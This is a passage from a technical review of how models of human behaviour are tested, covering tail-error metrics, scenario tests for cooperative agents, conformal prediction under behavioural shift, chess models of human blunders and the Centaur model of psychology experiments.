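*Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses this formula for the worst few per cent of predicted paths. The formula is generally called conditional value at risk, a term from finance.

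Suppose that two models each make 100 predictions. Model A is off by 1 metre in 95 cases and by 2 metres in the other five. Model B is off by 0.8 metres in 95 cases and by 3, 3, 4, 5 and 10 metres in the other five. B has the lower average error (1.01 metres compared with 1.05), but its average error over its worst 5% of predictions is 5 metres, compared with 2 for A.

A related measure, value at risk, reports only the error at the edge of the tail, which is 3 metres for model B. *Taming the Long Tail of Deep Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) proposed it for forecasts of people's and vehicles' paths. Value at risk is less sensitive than the tail average to a single freak result, but that is a drawback when the extreme cases matter most. If B's largest error were 100 metres instead of 10, its value at risk would still be 3 metres, while its tail average would rise to 23 metres.

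A prediction model's worst errors can be much larger than its average error. *SAIL* (2026) reports that one model, PGP, had an average error of 1.28 metres on a standard set of driving data but 8.86 metres on its worst 1% of cases. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) reports both the error on a fixed list of hard cases and the value at risk of the model's own errors. Reporting both is sensible because the fixed list allows comparison on the same cases, and the value at risk can reveal new failures elsewhere.

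Tail averages still need a lot of data. The worst 1% of 1,000 encounters is only 10 encounters, and the average leaves out any situation missing from the data. The largest errors may also be harmless, so developers can instead average the agent's worst results, such as the lowest 5% of team scores in a cooperative game. However, the human model may not have caused those results.

### Writing tests for unusual situations

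Developers can also describe an unusual situation and directly test how an agent handles it. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, did this for agents that play Overcooked. They borrowed the idea from programmers, who check how their code handles particular inputs. They had first tried pairing the agents with real people, but the results varied so much that they would have needed huge samples.

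The researchers listed situations that a robust agent should handle, and turned each into a starting position in which a person could easily tell what the agent should do. They then watched and played with trained agents to find more weaknesses. They left out any situation that had several sensible responses.

The result was ten types of test. Five concern the state of the kitchen. For example, someone has left a finished soup on a counter, and the agent should deliver it. Three concern what the partner is currently doing, such as insisting on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way. In the last two, the partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

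They ran each test 50 times in four new kitchens, with small changes to the starting position. For comparison, they measured the average reward each agent earned with 20 simulated partners. Ten were behaviour clones and ten were planners, which are programs that choose the next cooking task and can be slow or make mistakes, as people do.

No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests, and a higher pass rate often did not come with a higher average reward. When the researchers started training games from positions in recorded human play, the agents generally passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of clones and planners, instead of clones alone, left the pass rate about the same but raised the average reward, with the gain coming entirely from one of the four kitchens. The researchers think the reward rose because the 20 partners used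 to measure it were also a mixture.

They also tested the clones and planners themselves.

| Program | Kitchen tests passed | Partner tests passed | Partner tests that need memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Planner at its most capable | 86% | 95% | 75% | – |

The clone earned almost as much average reward as the fitted planner but passed far fewer tests. This is good evidence that average reward can miss large differences in robustness. But the same researchers wrote both the planner's list of tasks and the tests, which may have favoured the planner. They also didn't check whether agents that pass more tests work better with real people.

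A pass rate does not measure how often an agent will fail in use, because it gives each test the same weight no matter how common or serious the situation is. An agent that passes a test 50 times out of 50 could still fail up to about 6% of the time in that situation. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust, because nobody can think of every situation in advance.

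Later researchers have used the same approach. Biswas and colleagues' simulated cook, who always put onions on the counter, was a targeted test of whether agents notice a partner's strategy. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates four kinds of difficult customer for AI assistants that handle bookings and similar requests: people who ask for unavailable services, go off topic, get impatient or send incomplete messages. These categories come from marketing research and studies of real conversations, not only from the developers' imagination. The uncooperative participants whom Carroll and colleagues removed from their analysis would also be a good source of tests.

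### Searching for failures

A program can also search for situations or partners that make the agent fail. This is harder for cooperative agents than for competitive ones. Knott and colleagues point out that a simulated partner free to do anything could stand in front of the serving counter. No agent could then score, so the failure would not be evidence of a flaw in the agent. Limiting the partner to plausible behaviour avoids this, but the limits may also rule out things that people really do.

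A failure found by such a search can matter even if it never appears in a study, because many more people may use the agent. Behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions has a 0.3% chance of appearing in a study with 300 sessions, but it occurs about ten times a day in a product with a million daily sessions. People also change their behaviour when they start using an agent, so the absence of a behaviour from old recordings is weak evidence that it won't happen. The main objection to these searches is that people may never cause the failures they find, so developers should ask whether a person could plausibly act as the simulated partner did, and how bad the result would be.

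The number of failures in a search is not an estimate of how often they happen. To get one, a developer can make rare behaviour more common in simulation and then correct for this, a method known as importance sampling. Suppose the human model gives a 0.1% probability that the driver ahead brakes hard, but the developer makes the driver do so in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs. The agent crashes in 100 of those 500 runs and in none of the others. Each crash gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimated crash rate is

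$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0002$$

or 2 in 10,000. Without the change, 1,000 runs would include about one case of hard braking and probably no crash. But the estimate relies on the human model's probability for a rare action, which is where the model is least reliable. If drivers really brake hard 1% of the time, the crash rate is ten times as high.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a region around a forecast, so that the region contains what the person really does with a chosen probability. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, explain how to set the size of the region. The developer takes $K$ past interactions that the model did not learn from and finds the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. With these errors sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold for a target of $1-\alpha$ is the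 error in position

$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past interactions and a 95% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 2 metres, the planner keeps 2 metres further from the predicted path than it otherwise would.

This works because, if the new interaction comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the threshold. The method assumes nothing else about how people behave, and it works even with a poor model, although the region is then larger. A comparison of two models should therefore include the size of their regions as well as their coverage, the share of cases in which the region contains what happened.

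The 95% is an average over new interactions and over the sets of past interactions that the developer might have collected. For a given set of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points, and for a set of 999, by about 0.7. The method can work well on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, reports that the method brought coverage close to the 95% target on motorways.

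The guarantee does not limit the size of the errors in the remaining 5%, and reducing that share takes a lot of data. A 95% target requires at least 19 past interactions, and a 99.99% target at least 9,999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the region becomes infinitely large.

### High coverage overall, low coverage where it matters

Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters are critical, and a prediction region misses the other driver in all 100 of them and in 400 routine ones. Its coverage is 95% overall, 96% in routine encounters and zero in critical ones.

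*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a less extreme version of this in forecasts for people with Alzheimer's disease. Coverage was too high for the majority, whose progress was easy to predict, and too low for high-risk patients, so overall coverage looked fine. Averaging over time can hide the same problem. The method in *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts its threshold as the agent acts, and guarantees a limit on the fraction of time steps in which the error is too large. If that limit is 5%, all 20 of the errors allowed in 400 steps could happen while two cars cross paths.

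One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of situation. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for driving scenarios, because junctions and roundabouts, for example, are not equally hard to predict. But each group then needs enough data. With only 10 critical encounters, the highest coverage target that gives a finite threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. *CHOIR* (2026), which predicts the severity of crash injuries, had at least 2,787 records in the smallest group it used to set thresholds.

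No method can guarantee exact coverage in every possible situation without giving regions too large to be useful. CHOIR therefore makes its guarantees only for groups chosen in advance. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, instead group cases by the model's confidence and by a separate estimate of whether that confidence is justified. This targets confident errors, which are especially dangerous for an agent, but they tested it on images, not human behaviour. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates how coverage varies between situations and reports shortfalls and excesses separately, so they can't cancel out.

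### When the agent changes people's behaviour

The guarantee also assumes that people will behave as they did in the past interactions, which may not be true once an agent uses the new threshold. A car that keeps further away from pedestrians, for instance, may make them more willing to cross.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows that coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new behaviour. Suppose close merges make up 0.2% of the past data but 20% of encounters with the new agent, and nothing else changes. The distance is 0.198, so a 95% coverage guarantee falls to about 75%, though actual coverage may be higher.

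Binny and Dixit deal with this by repeating the calibration. The agent acts with the current threshold, and the developer records how others respond and uses the new errors to set the next threshold. If others react weakly enough to each change, the process stabilises. In simulations with two or three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. However, the guarantee applies only once the behaviour is stable, so the agent may be unsafe before then.

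Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for the next change:

$$r_{\text{next}} = q + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{next}} - \pi_{\text{now}} \rVert$$

Here $q$ is the threshold from the latest data, the double bars denote the largest change in the agent's planned actions, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how much people's paths shift per unit of that change. If a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.5 metres for each 1 m/s change in the car's speed, and the new plan changes the speed by up to 0.4 m/s, the margin is 0.2 metres. The new plan also depends on the threshold, so the method has to find a plan and a threshold that together satisfy the formula.

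A test of this method used a simulated car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, with a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reaction. The target coverage was 90%, but coverage fell to near zero with a threshold based only on the initial data. Recalibrating after every change without the margin also led to near-zero coverage in the early rounds, though coverage later recovered. With the margin, coverage stayed at the target throughout. The final threshold was about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the fixed one, and the car performed its task less efficiently.

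Low coverage doesn't always lead to collisions. In a second simulation with six drones, every method, including those without the margin, avoided collisions in all runs. But each round had only 100 test runs, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3% for its collision rate.

The method's guarantee depends on knowing $\beta$ and starting with a safe threshold. A developer probably couldn't be sure of $\beta$ for real pedestrians, since a small change in a car's speed can determine whether someone waits or steps into the road. The method also needs new data after every change to the agent, and the car simulation used 1,000 runs each time.

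*When Environments Shift* (2026) adjusts conformal prediction for changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) applies the idea to general measures of loss, which could let a developer limit average harm as well as the number of misses.

If people react strongly enough to a predictor, more data won't help. Mahrous and Di Pietro let $L$ be the most that behaviour can change, in total variation distance, for each unit of change in the predictor. When $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the target coverage in every such environment without sometimes giving a region that includes every possible outcome. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-L)^2$, so $L = 0.5$ requires 4 times as much data as $L = 0$, and $L = 0.9$ requires 100 times as much. These are worst-case results. A particular group of people may be easier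 to predict, but a developer would need evidence of how they react to the agent to know that.

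## Can models predict the mistakes people make?

In chess, the best models of human play predict a person's exact move about 57% of the time, but there is much less evidence on how well they predict mistakes. Chess is well suited to studying mistakes because the website Lichess publishes records of billions of games, and engines (chess programs far stronger than any person) can grade every move. Nearly everyone who plays a rated game also wants to win, whereas in other settings it is often hard to tell whether an action was poor by the person's own aims.

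An engine scores a position in hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, use a formula from Lichess to convert a score of $x$ centipawns into a probability of winning:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368x}}$$

They call a move a blunder if it lowers this probability by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. In an equal position, losing one pawn lowers it from 50% to 41%, which falls just short of a blunder, and losing two lowers it to 32%. But for a player who is ten pawns ahead, losing two lowers it only from 97.5% to 95%.

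### From Maia to Maia-3

The Maia models are behaviour clones trained on chess games from Lichess. The first Maia (2020) was a set of neural networks, each trained on games by players in one range of Elo ratings. These ratings measure playing strength, from about 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. Maia-2 (2024) is a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Neither version uses earlier positions from the game. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*, uses the current position and the seven before it. Adding this history raised accuracy substantially, but adding more than seven past positions brought no significant further gain.

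Researchers test a model by giving it positions from games kept out of training, along with the players' ratings, and measuring its move-matching accuracy (how often the move it rates most likely is the one the person played). Monroe and colleagues used 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Other researchers had compiled this test set for Allie, a network that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

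| Model | Sees earlier moves or positions | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (general language model) | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Yes | 57.1% |

Accuracy on these positions has risen by 5.5 percentage points since 2020. Most of the gain came with models that use the game's history. Even a general-purpose language model did better than Maia-2.

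*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports 55.23% accuracy for a smaller model that sees the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. This comes from a different test, with 1.1 million positions from rapid games, which are slower than blitz. The paper compares it with 53.25% for Maia-2, a figure taken from the Maia-2 paper, which used its own test positions. Otter's test also includes the opening, where its accuracy was 52.5%. Without the first 15 moves by each player, its accuracy would be 57.4%, so the choice of positions changes the result by more than Otter's reported lead over Maia-2.

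Results from different papers differ slightly even on the same test set. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested several models on the Allie positions and got 50.4% for Maia and 56.4% for Allie, compared with 51.6% and 55.7% in the table above. Some of the difference may arise because *UniMaia* reports leaving out the first ten turns, while Monroe and colleagues describe the set as leaving out the first ten moves, which in chess usually means ten turns by each player. A one-point gap between results from two papers is not good evidence that one model is better.

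Progress has also been slowest for the players who make the most mistakes. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) compared Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same positions from rapid games. Maia-3 was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than Maia-2 for players rated 900–1200 (52.1% compared with 48.7%), but 9.2 points more accurate for those rated 2500–2800 (61.2% compared with 52.0%). The gain was larger for strong players probably partly because Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or more in one category. Still, a large part of the rise in average accuracy comes from better predictions of strong players.

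### The most likely move and a sampled move

A model can predict people perfectly and still make fewer mistakes than they do, if it always plays its most likely move. Suppose 100 players of equal strength reach the same position, where 60 choose the best move, 25 choose a slightly weaker move and 15 blunder. A perfect model gives these moves probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. It never blunders here if it always plays the most likely move, but it blunders 15% of the time, as people do, if it draws its move at random from these probabilities, which is called sampling.

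Sampling makes the model's play more human but lowers its accuracy. The most likely move matches a randomly chosen player 60% of the time, while a sampled move matches only

$$0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 = 44.5\%$$

Siu and Istead report both kinds of accuracy. The second is the average probability the model assigned to the move played, which is how often a move sampled from the model would match it.

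| Test set | Maia: most likely / sampled | Maia-2: most likely / sampled | Allie: most likely / sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allie blitz positions | 50.4% / 38.2% | 52.3% / 41.0% | 56.4% / 44.1% |
| Original Maia positions | 51.2% / 38.6% | 53.0% / 41.7% | 57.2% / 44.8% |
| Maia-2 rapid positions | 50.9% / 38.3% | 52.8% / 41.4% | 56.0% / 43.5% |

Sampling lowers each model's accuracy by about 12 points. Even the perfect model in the example loses 15.5 points, so the drop doesn't mean that sampling is a worse way to imitate people. But sampled accuracy is 1 minus the error rate defined earlier, so a model could raise it by putting all its probability on the most common move. In the example, its sampled play would then contain no blunders.

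If most players fall for a well-hidden trap, a model that always plays its most likely move will blunder every time in that position. Suppose people blunder 10% of the time in each of nine ordinary positions and 60% of the time in a tenth, for an average of 15%. The most likely move is a blunder only in the tenth position, so a model that always plays it blunders 10% of the time overall. Sampling moves from the model's probabilities gives a rate of 15%, if those probabilities are right.

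A developer who wants a human proxy that makes realistic mistakes should therefore sample its moves and check whether it blunders as often as people of the same rating, since neither kind of accuracy measures this.

### Predicting that a blunder will occur

A coach may want to know whether a player is about to go wrong, even if nobody can say which bad move they will choose. A human model can answer this if an engine first marks the set $B(s)$ of legal moves in position $s$ that would be blunders:

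$$P(\text{blunder} \mid s) = \sum_{a \in B(s)} \pi_H(a \mid s)$$

If three moves are blunders and the model gives them probabilities of 4%, 5% and 6%, it predicts a 15% chance of a blunder, even though each of these moves is unlikely. Researchers can score such forecasts with the Brier score and check their calibration, as with any event that either happens or doesn't.

Move-matching accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of these forecasts. Two models may both give 60% to the best move in a position, while the first gives the remaining 40% to sensible alternatives and the second gives it to blunders. Their top choice is the same, so they get the same move-matching score, but the first model puts the chance of a blunder at 0% and the second puts it at 40%.

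The headline results for Maia-3 and Otter all measure how well the models match players' moves. Tarun Kumar S says that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders, but gives no figures. The paper's explanation is that blunders are rare and so count for little in training. Their rarity explains why a blunder is seldom the move Otter rates most likely, but not why the probabilities would be too low. Otter learns by minimising log loss, which is a proper score, so if players blunder in 10% of similar positions, the best prediction gives blunders a total probability of 10%. Adding up these probabilities over the test positions and comparing the total with the number of actual blunders would show whether Otter underpredicts them.

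Carlson's results suggest that Maia-3 has the opposite problem with elite players, predicting mistakes that they usually avoid. Matilda uses an engine to score the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, then adjusts their probabilities with a small network. In about 5% of the positions from players rated 2800 or more, Maia-3's most likely move was at least a pawn worse than the engine's best. The players avoided that move in 69% of these positions, and those rated above 3000 avoided it in 83%. Maia-3's training data included few games from such players.

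To find out what the engine contributes, Carlson trained two versions of Matilda on the same data, one with the engine's scores and one without. The table shows how the scores changed Matilda's log loss on these players' moves.

| Maia-3's most likely move | Player chose the engine's best move | Player chose another move |
|---|---|---|
| At least a pawn worse than the best | 41% lower | 4% higher |
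| Sound | 21% lower | 4% higher |

Overall, the engine's scores reduced log loss by 3.4%. But they made predictions worse whenever the player chose a different move from the engine, which includes every blunder. Many moves the engine didn't choose were still good, so the table doesn't prove that predictions of blunders got worse. It shows that a model can improve on average by getting better at predicting good moves, without getting better at predicting the rest. A developer who cares about mistakes needs to score predictions of them separately.

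### What the standard test leaves out

The Allie test set leaves out the opening because models can easily memorise common openings. It also leaves out all moves after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, because people's moves are then harder to predict. Both choices are reasonable for comparing models, but they mean the test doesn't cover mistakes people make in the opening or when they are nearly out of time.

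Players know many opening moves by heart and probably blunder less there, so removing the opening raises the share of mistakes in the test. Removing hurried moves lowers that share, because blunders become much more common under time pressure. An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects can combine.

| Part of the game | Moves | Blunder rate | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 250 | 2% | 5 |
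| Later, with enough time | 600 | 8% | 48 |
| Later, short of time | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.3% | 83 |

The test keeps only the 600 moves in the second row, so its blunder rate is 8%, almost the same as for whole games. But it leaves out 35 of the 83 blunders, including every one made in a hurry. A developer could conclude that the test has a realistic share of mistakes, even though it covers only one kind.

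Monroe and colleagues also removed moves made under time pressure from Maia-3's training data, so there is little reason to expect the model to predict well what people do with ten seconds left. Otter receives the clock times as input, which raised its accuracy by 2.4 points. The gain was at least 2 points in every rating group, which suggests that the clock affects players of all strengths. Researchers would need to compare predicted and actual blunder rates for different amounts of remaining time to learn whether the clock times help predict mistakes in particular.

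### Individual players

An agent that often works or plays with the same person could benefit from a model of that person's habits and typical mistakes. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous 20th-century players. They left the network unchanged and trained only a new set of input numbers for each player to replace the usual rating category. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. It rose by 1.4 points for Alexander Alekhine but fell slightly for three players.

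Sogliuzzo and colleagues question whether accuracy is a good measure of style. A player who likes two moves equally can play only one, and a model that picks the other is marked wrong. They propose comparing the overall pattern of play instead. A neural network compresses the board before and after each move, and a second method assigns the result to one of 225 cells on a map. They then compare how often the player's moves and the model's moves land in each cell, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no overlap.

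Two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average, while games by different players always differed by at least 0.101. The measure can therefore tell these players apart. The adapted model reduced the average distance from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a search that looks ahead before choosing a move reduced the distance to 0.101, but accuracy dropped to 26.3%.

They warn that search may just spread the moves more evenly over the map, which would lower the distance without making the style more authentic. The model with the best style score chose a different move from the player nearly three quarters of the time. Such a model may be acceptable as a practice opponent that should feel like Bobby Fischer, but it is no use to an agent that has to predict his next move.

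Other attempts at modelling individuals have had mixed results. According to Carlson, earlier researchers gained 4 to 5 points by retraining Maia for each player, but this took at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games, the original model was often better. Carlson's own player profiles have only 32 numbers each and start to help after about two games, but they reduced log loss by just 0.41% across players rated 2500 or more. In a separate test on weaker players, the reduction grew from 0.28% for those rated 2250–2500 to 1.39% for those rated 1000–1250, perhaps because weaker players differ more in the moves they consider. The profiles made predictions slightly worse for strong players with less than ten seconds left, so knowing who is playing may help least when people are most likely to blunder.

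### Human biases in unfamiliar positions

An agent can lead people into positions that rarely occur in human games, where a clone may stop behaving like a person. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, checked for this in games that a team of two programs played against an engine. The team consisted of the version of Maia for players rated 1900 and Leela, which learned chess by self-play without human data. At each turn, the team picked at random between the two programs' moves, so the games didn't resemble ordinary human play.

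The researchers collected 10,000 cases in which Maia and Leela disagreed and looked for biases described in a book on moves that people tend to overlook. Maia captured, checked and castled more often than Leela and made fewer moves along the edges of the board, as would be expected of a human. But people are also said to overlook backward moves, and Maia was no less likely than Leela to make them.

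This is some evidence that Maia stays human-like in unfamiliar positions. However, the comparison is with Leela, not people, so it can't show whether Maia captures as often as a person would in the same position. It also measures what kinds of moves Maia tends to play, not whether Maia misses the good moves that people miss.

The same experiment illustrates why an agent needs to foresee its partner's mistakes. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, the researchers let a much stronger engine choose between their moves. The team scored at most 0.50 points per game (with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw), compared with 0.40 for Maia alone. A network trained only on the results of the team's games scored 0.54, although it didn't see the two proposed moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the stronger engine overestimated its teammates because it judged each move as if the engine itself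 would play the rest of the game. The trained network lost its advantage when Leela was much stronger than Maia.

### How Maia-2 imitates weaker players

A model can make a beginner's mistakes even when it has the information needed to avoid them. Jiao and colleagues studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most likely move is a blunder at the lowest rating setting but the best move at higher settings. They asked whether the low setting removes information about the position, such as which pieces are under threat, or whether the network keeps that information but doesn't use it.

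First, they trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity. These classifiers were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed between rating settings. The small change is not very surprising, because the first part of Maia-2 processes the board before the rating has any effect. The classifiers show only that the network contains this information, so the researchers also tested whether it was enough to find better moves.

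They retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into move probabilities, with a separate version for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, the share of new positions in which the model chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the layer had trained only on the network's activity at the highest rating setting. The network had therefore kept most of what it needed to find the best move while imitating a weak player. A layer trained for one concept usually did worse than the original on others, so the new layers did not make the network a better player in general.

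The positions were chosen because Maia-2 blunders in them, so the blunder rates don't apply to ordinary games. The study also examines the model's choices, not those of real players. Still, it suggests that a model's mistakes can look like a person's but have a different cause. This difference may not matter to an agent that only needs to predict the next move, but it could matter to a tutor. A hint that works for a model that already has the information may not help a student who doesn't know the idea behind the hint.

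### What may not carry over from chess

Chess researchers have far more data than most developers. Otter was trained on 117 million games, while the human models for Overcooked and Minecraft were trained on very few recordings. So little data may not include most of the mistakes that people make. The record of who played can also be misleading. Carlson found that 76% to 98% of the raw data for players rated above 3000 came from chess programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, although data from club players was almost entirely clean.

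Chess also has a finite list of legal moves, a known goal and a rating for every player. The user of an AI assistant can write almost anything, may not have a clear goal and has no measured skill level. Without an engine to grade each message, researchers would need people to judge which messages are mistakes, and they may disagree. In a cooperative task such as the kitchen game, whether an action is a mistake can also depend on what the partner does.

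The value of context seems more likely to carry over. Maia-3 and Otter predicted people better when given the history of the game, and the Minecraft human model also improved with the history of play. Time pressure affects people in many other tasks, so a model of a driver or a cook may also need to include how much time the person has to decide.

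## How are models of behaviour as a whole tested?

Most of the human models discussed so far cover a single task, and most of the tests score one action at a time. A model of behaviour as a whole can mean one that covers many kinds of task, from gambling to memory tests, or one that reproduces stretches of behaviour, such as a complete session of an experiment or several seconds of traffic.

Researchers test how broadly a model applies by scoring its predictions on people and tasks that were not in its training data. To test longer sequences of behaviour, they let the model run on its own and compare what it does with what people do. A model can pass the first test and fail the second, because it may predict each choice well from a person's earlier choices but behave quite differently from people when it must rely on its own earlier choices.

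### One model for 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model meant to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The paper's data set, Psych-101, compiles records of 160 psychology experiments, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each participant's session is rewritten as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and every response. Much of the data comes from learning and decision-making tasks, such as "bandit" tasks, in which a person repeatedly picks between options with unknown payoffs.

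The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training minimised log loss on the human responses only, so the model was not trained to predict the instructions. Centaur is therefore a single behaviour clone for many tasks, built on what Llama learned from ordinary text.

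Centaur was tested in four increasingly unfamiliar settings. The first used the 10% of participants in each experiment who had been kept out of training. The other three used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the log loss for Centaur, for Llama without fine-tuning, and for models that psychologists had designed for each kind of task.

| What was new | Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
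|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Psych-101 experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Story | Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Structure | Bandit task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of 64% to what new participants did, compared with 57% for the cognitive models (both calculated from log loss). It predicted behaviour better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where there was a cognitive model to compare. It also did well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral choices and economic games.

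Scores in different rows of the table are not comparable, because log loss depends on the number of options. Random guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three, so the cognitive model was only slightly better than guessing on the three-option task. Centaur's lead on that task is large partly because the cognitive model's parameters came from a two-option task.

The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage in the first test because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants, whereas psychologists usually fit each person separately. Centaur's input includes everything a participant has done so far, so it can pick up individual habits. The lottery experiment in the section on scoring showed that even roughly sorting people into groups can reduce prediction error a good deal.

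Centaur might also outperform Llama only because it has learned which answers are allowed. A language model spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, so Llama scores lower whenever it gives some probability to a word that isn't a possible answer. Fine-tuning would correct this without teaching the model anything about people. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) removed this effect by counting only the permitted answers. On all nine sets of human responses in that benchmark, Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, still predicted people better than a Llama model of the same size. Fine-tuning on human choices therefore seems to teach these models something about how people choose.

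### A broad model as a reference point

A broad model can help researchers estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. The completeness measure described earlier needs an estimate of the lowest achievable error, which normally takes many observations of each situation. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur to get this estimate for an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Each participant chose between two products after seeing whether four experts of varying reliability had rated each one positively.

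Asked to explain the participants' choices, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations brought the score to 71.7. Centaur's advantage in this task had come from a pattern that a simple formula could also express once the researchers had identified it.

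### Does Centaur use the instructions?

A model that covers many tasks should respond to what each task asks of people. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, checked this by removing information from Centaur's input. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
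- They deleted everything except the sequence of keys that the participant had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time.

All three changes made Centaur's predictions worse, so it uses the context. But without the instructions, or with the false ones, it still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, and with only the sequence of keys, it did so on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

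People do tend to repeat their last choice, and a good predictor should use that tendency. The false instruction is also a strange test of prediction, because the text that follows it shows a participant who often presses other keys, and any sensible reader would expect this person to go on ignoring the instruction. The experiment therefore shows only that a low log loss on these tasks isn't evidence that a model understands their rules. A developer who wants to know how people would react to a change in the rules needs a different test. Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

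One such test checks whether people's behaviour changes between two versions of a task as the model predicts. The horizon task is well suited to this. A participant plays two slot machines, and the experimenter dictates the first four choices, which often show more results from one machine than the other. The participant then gets either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile with six, because the participant can use what they learn in later choices.

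Hou found that people chose the less familiar machine on their first free choice 10 percentage points more often when they had six free choices than when they had one. Given the same histories, eight models predicted changes between −0.5 and 2.6 points. One of the eight, Minitaur, had a log loss on the task (0.409) close to that of a learning model fitted to other participants (0.400). The human data came from only six people, but every model's predicted change was smaller than the human change by a statistically significant amount.

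A model can miss an effect of this size with little change in its average score. Suppose people choose the less familiar machine 40% of the time with one choice left and 50% with six, while a model predicts 45% in both cases. Ignoring the difference adds only 0.005 to the model's log loss on those choices, but an agent that used the model to decide how many options to offer someone would get the wrong answer.

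Other critics object to the conclusions that Binz and colleagues draw about the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has not faced severe tests, that it lacks basic limits of human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly under absurd instructions, and that predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions on theoretical grounds whether a match in behaviour shows that the model works as the mind does. Someone building an agent may be content with an opaque model that predicts well, so the lack of an explanation matters less to them than to psychologists. Both should care about the lack of human limits, because a model without them may give superhuman answers when the task differs from those in its training data.

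### Why a model should also run on its own

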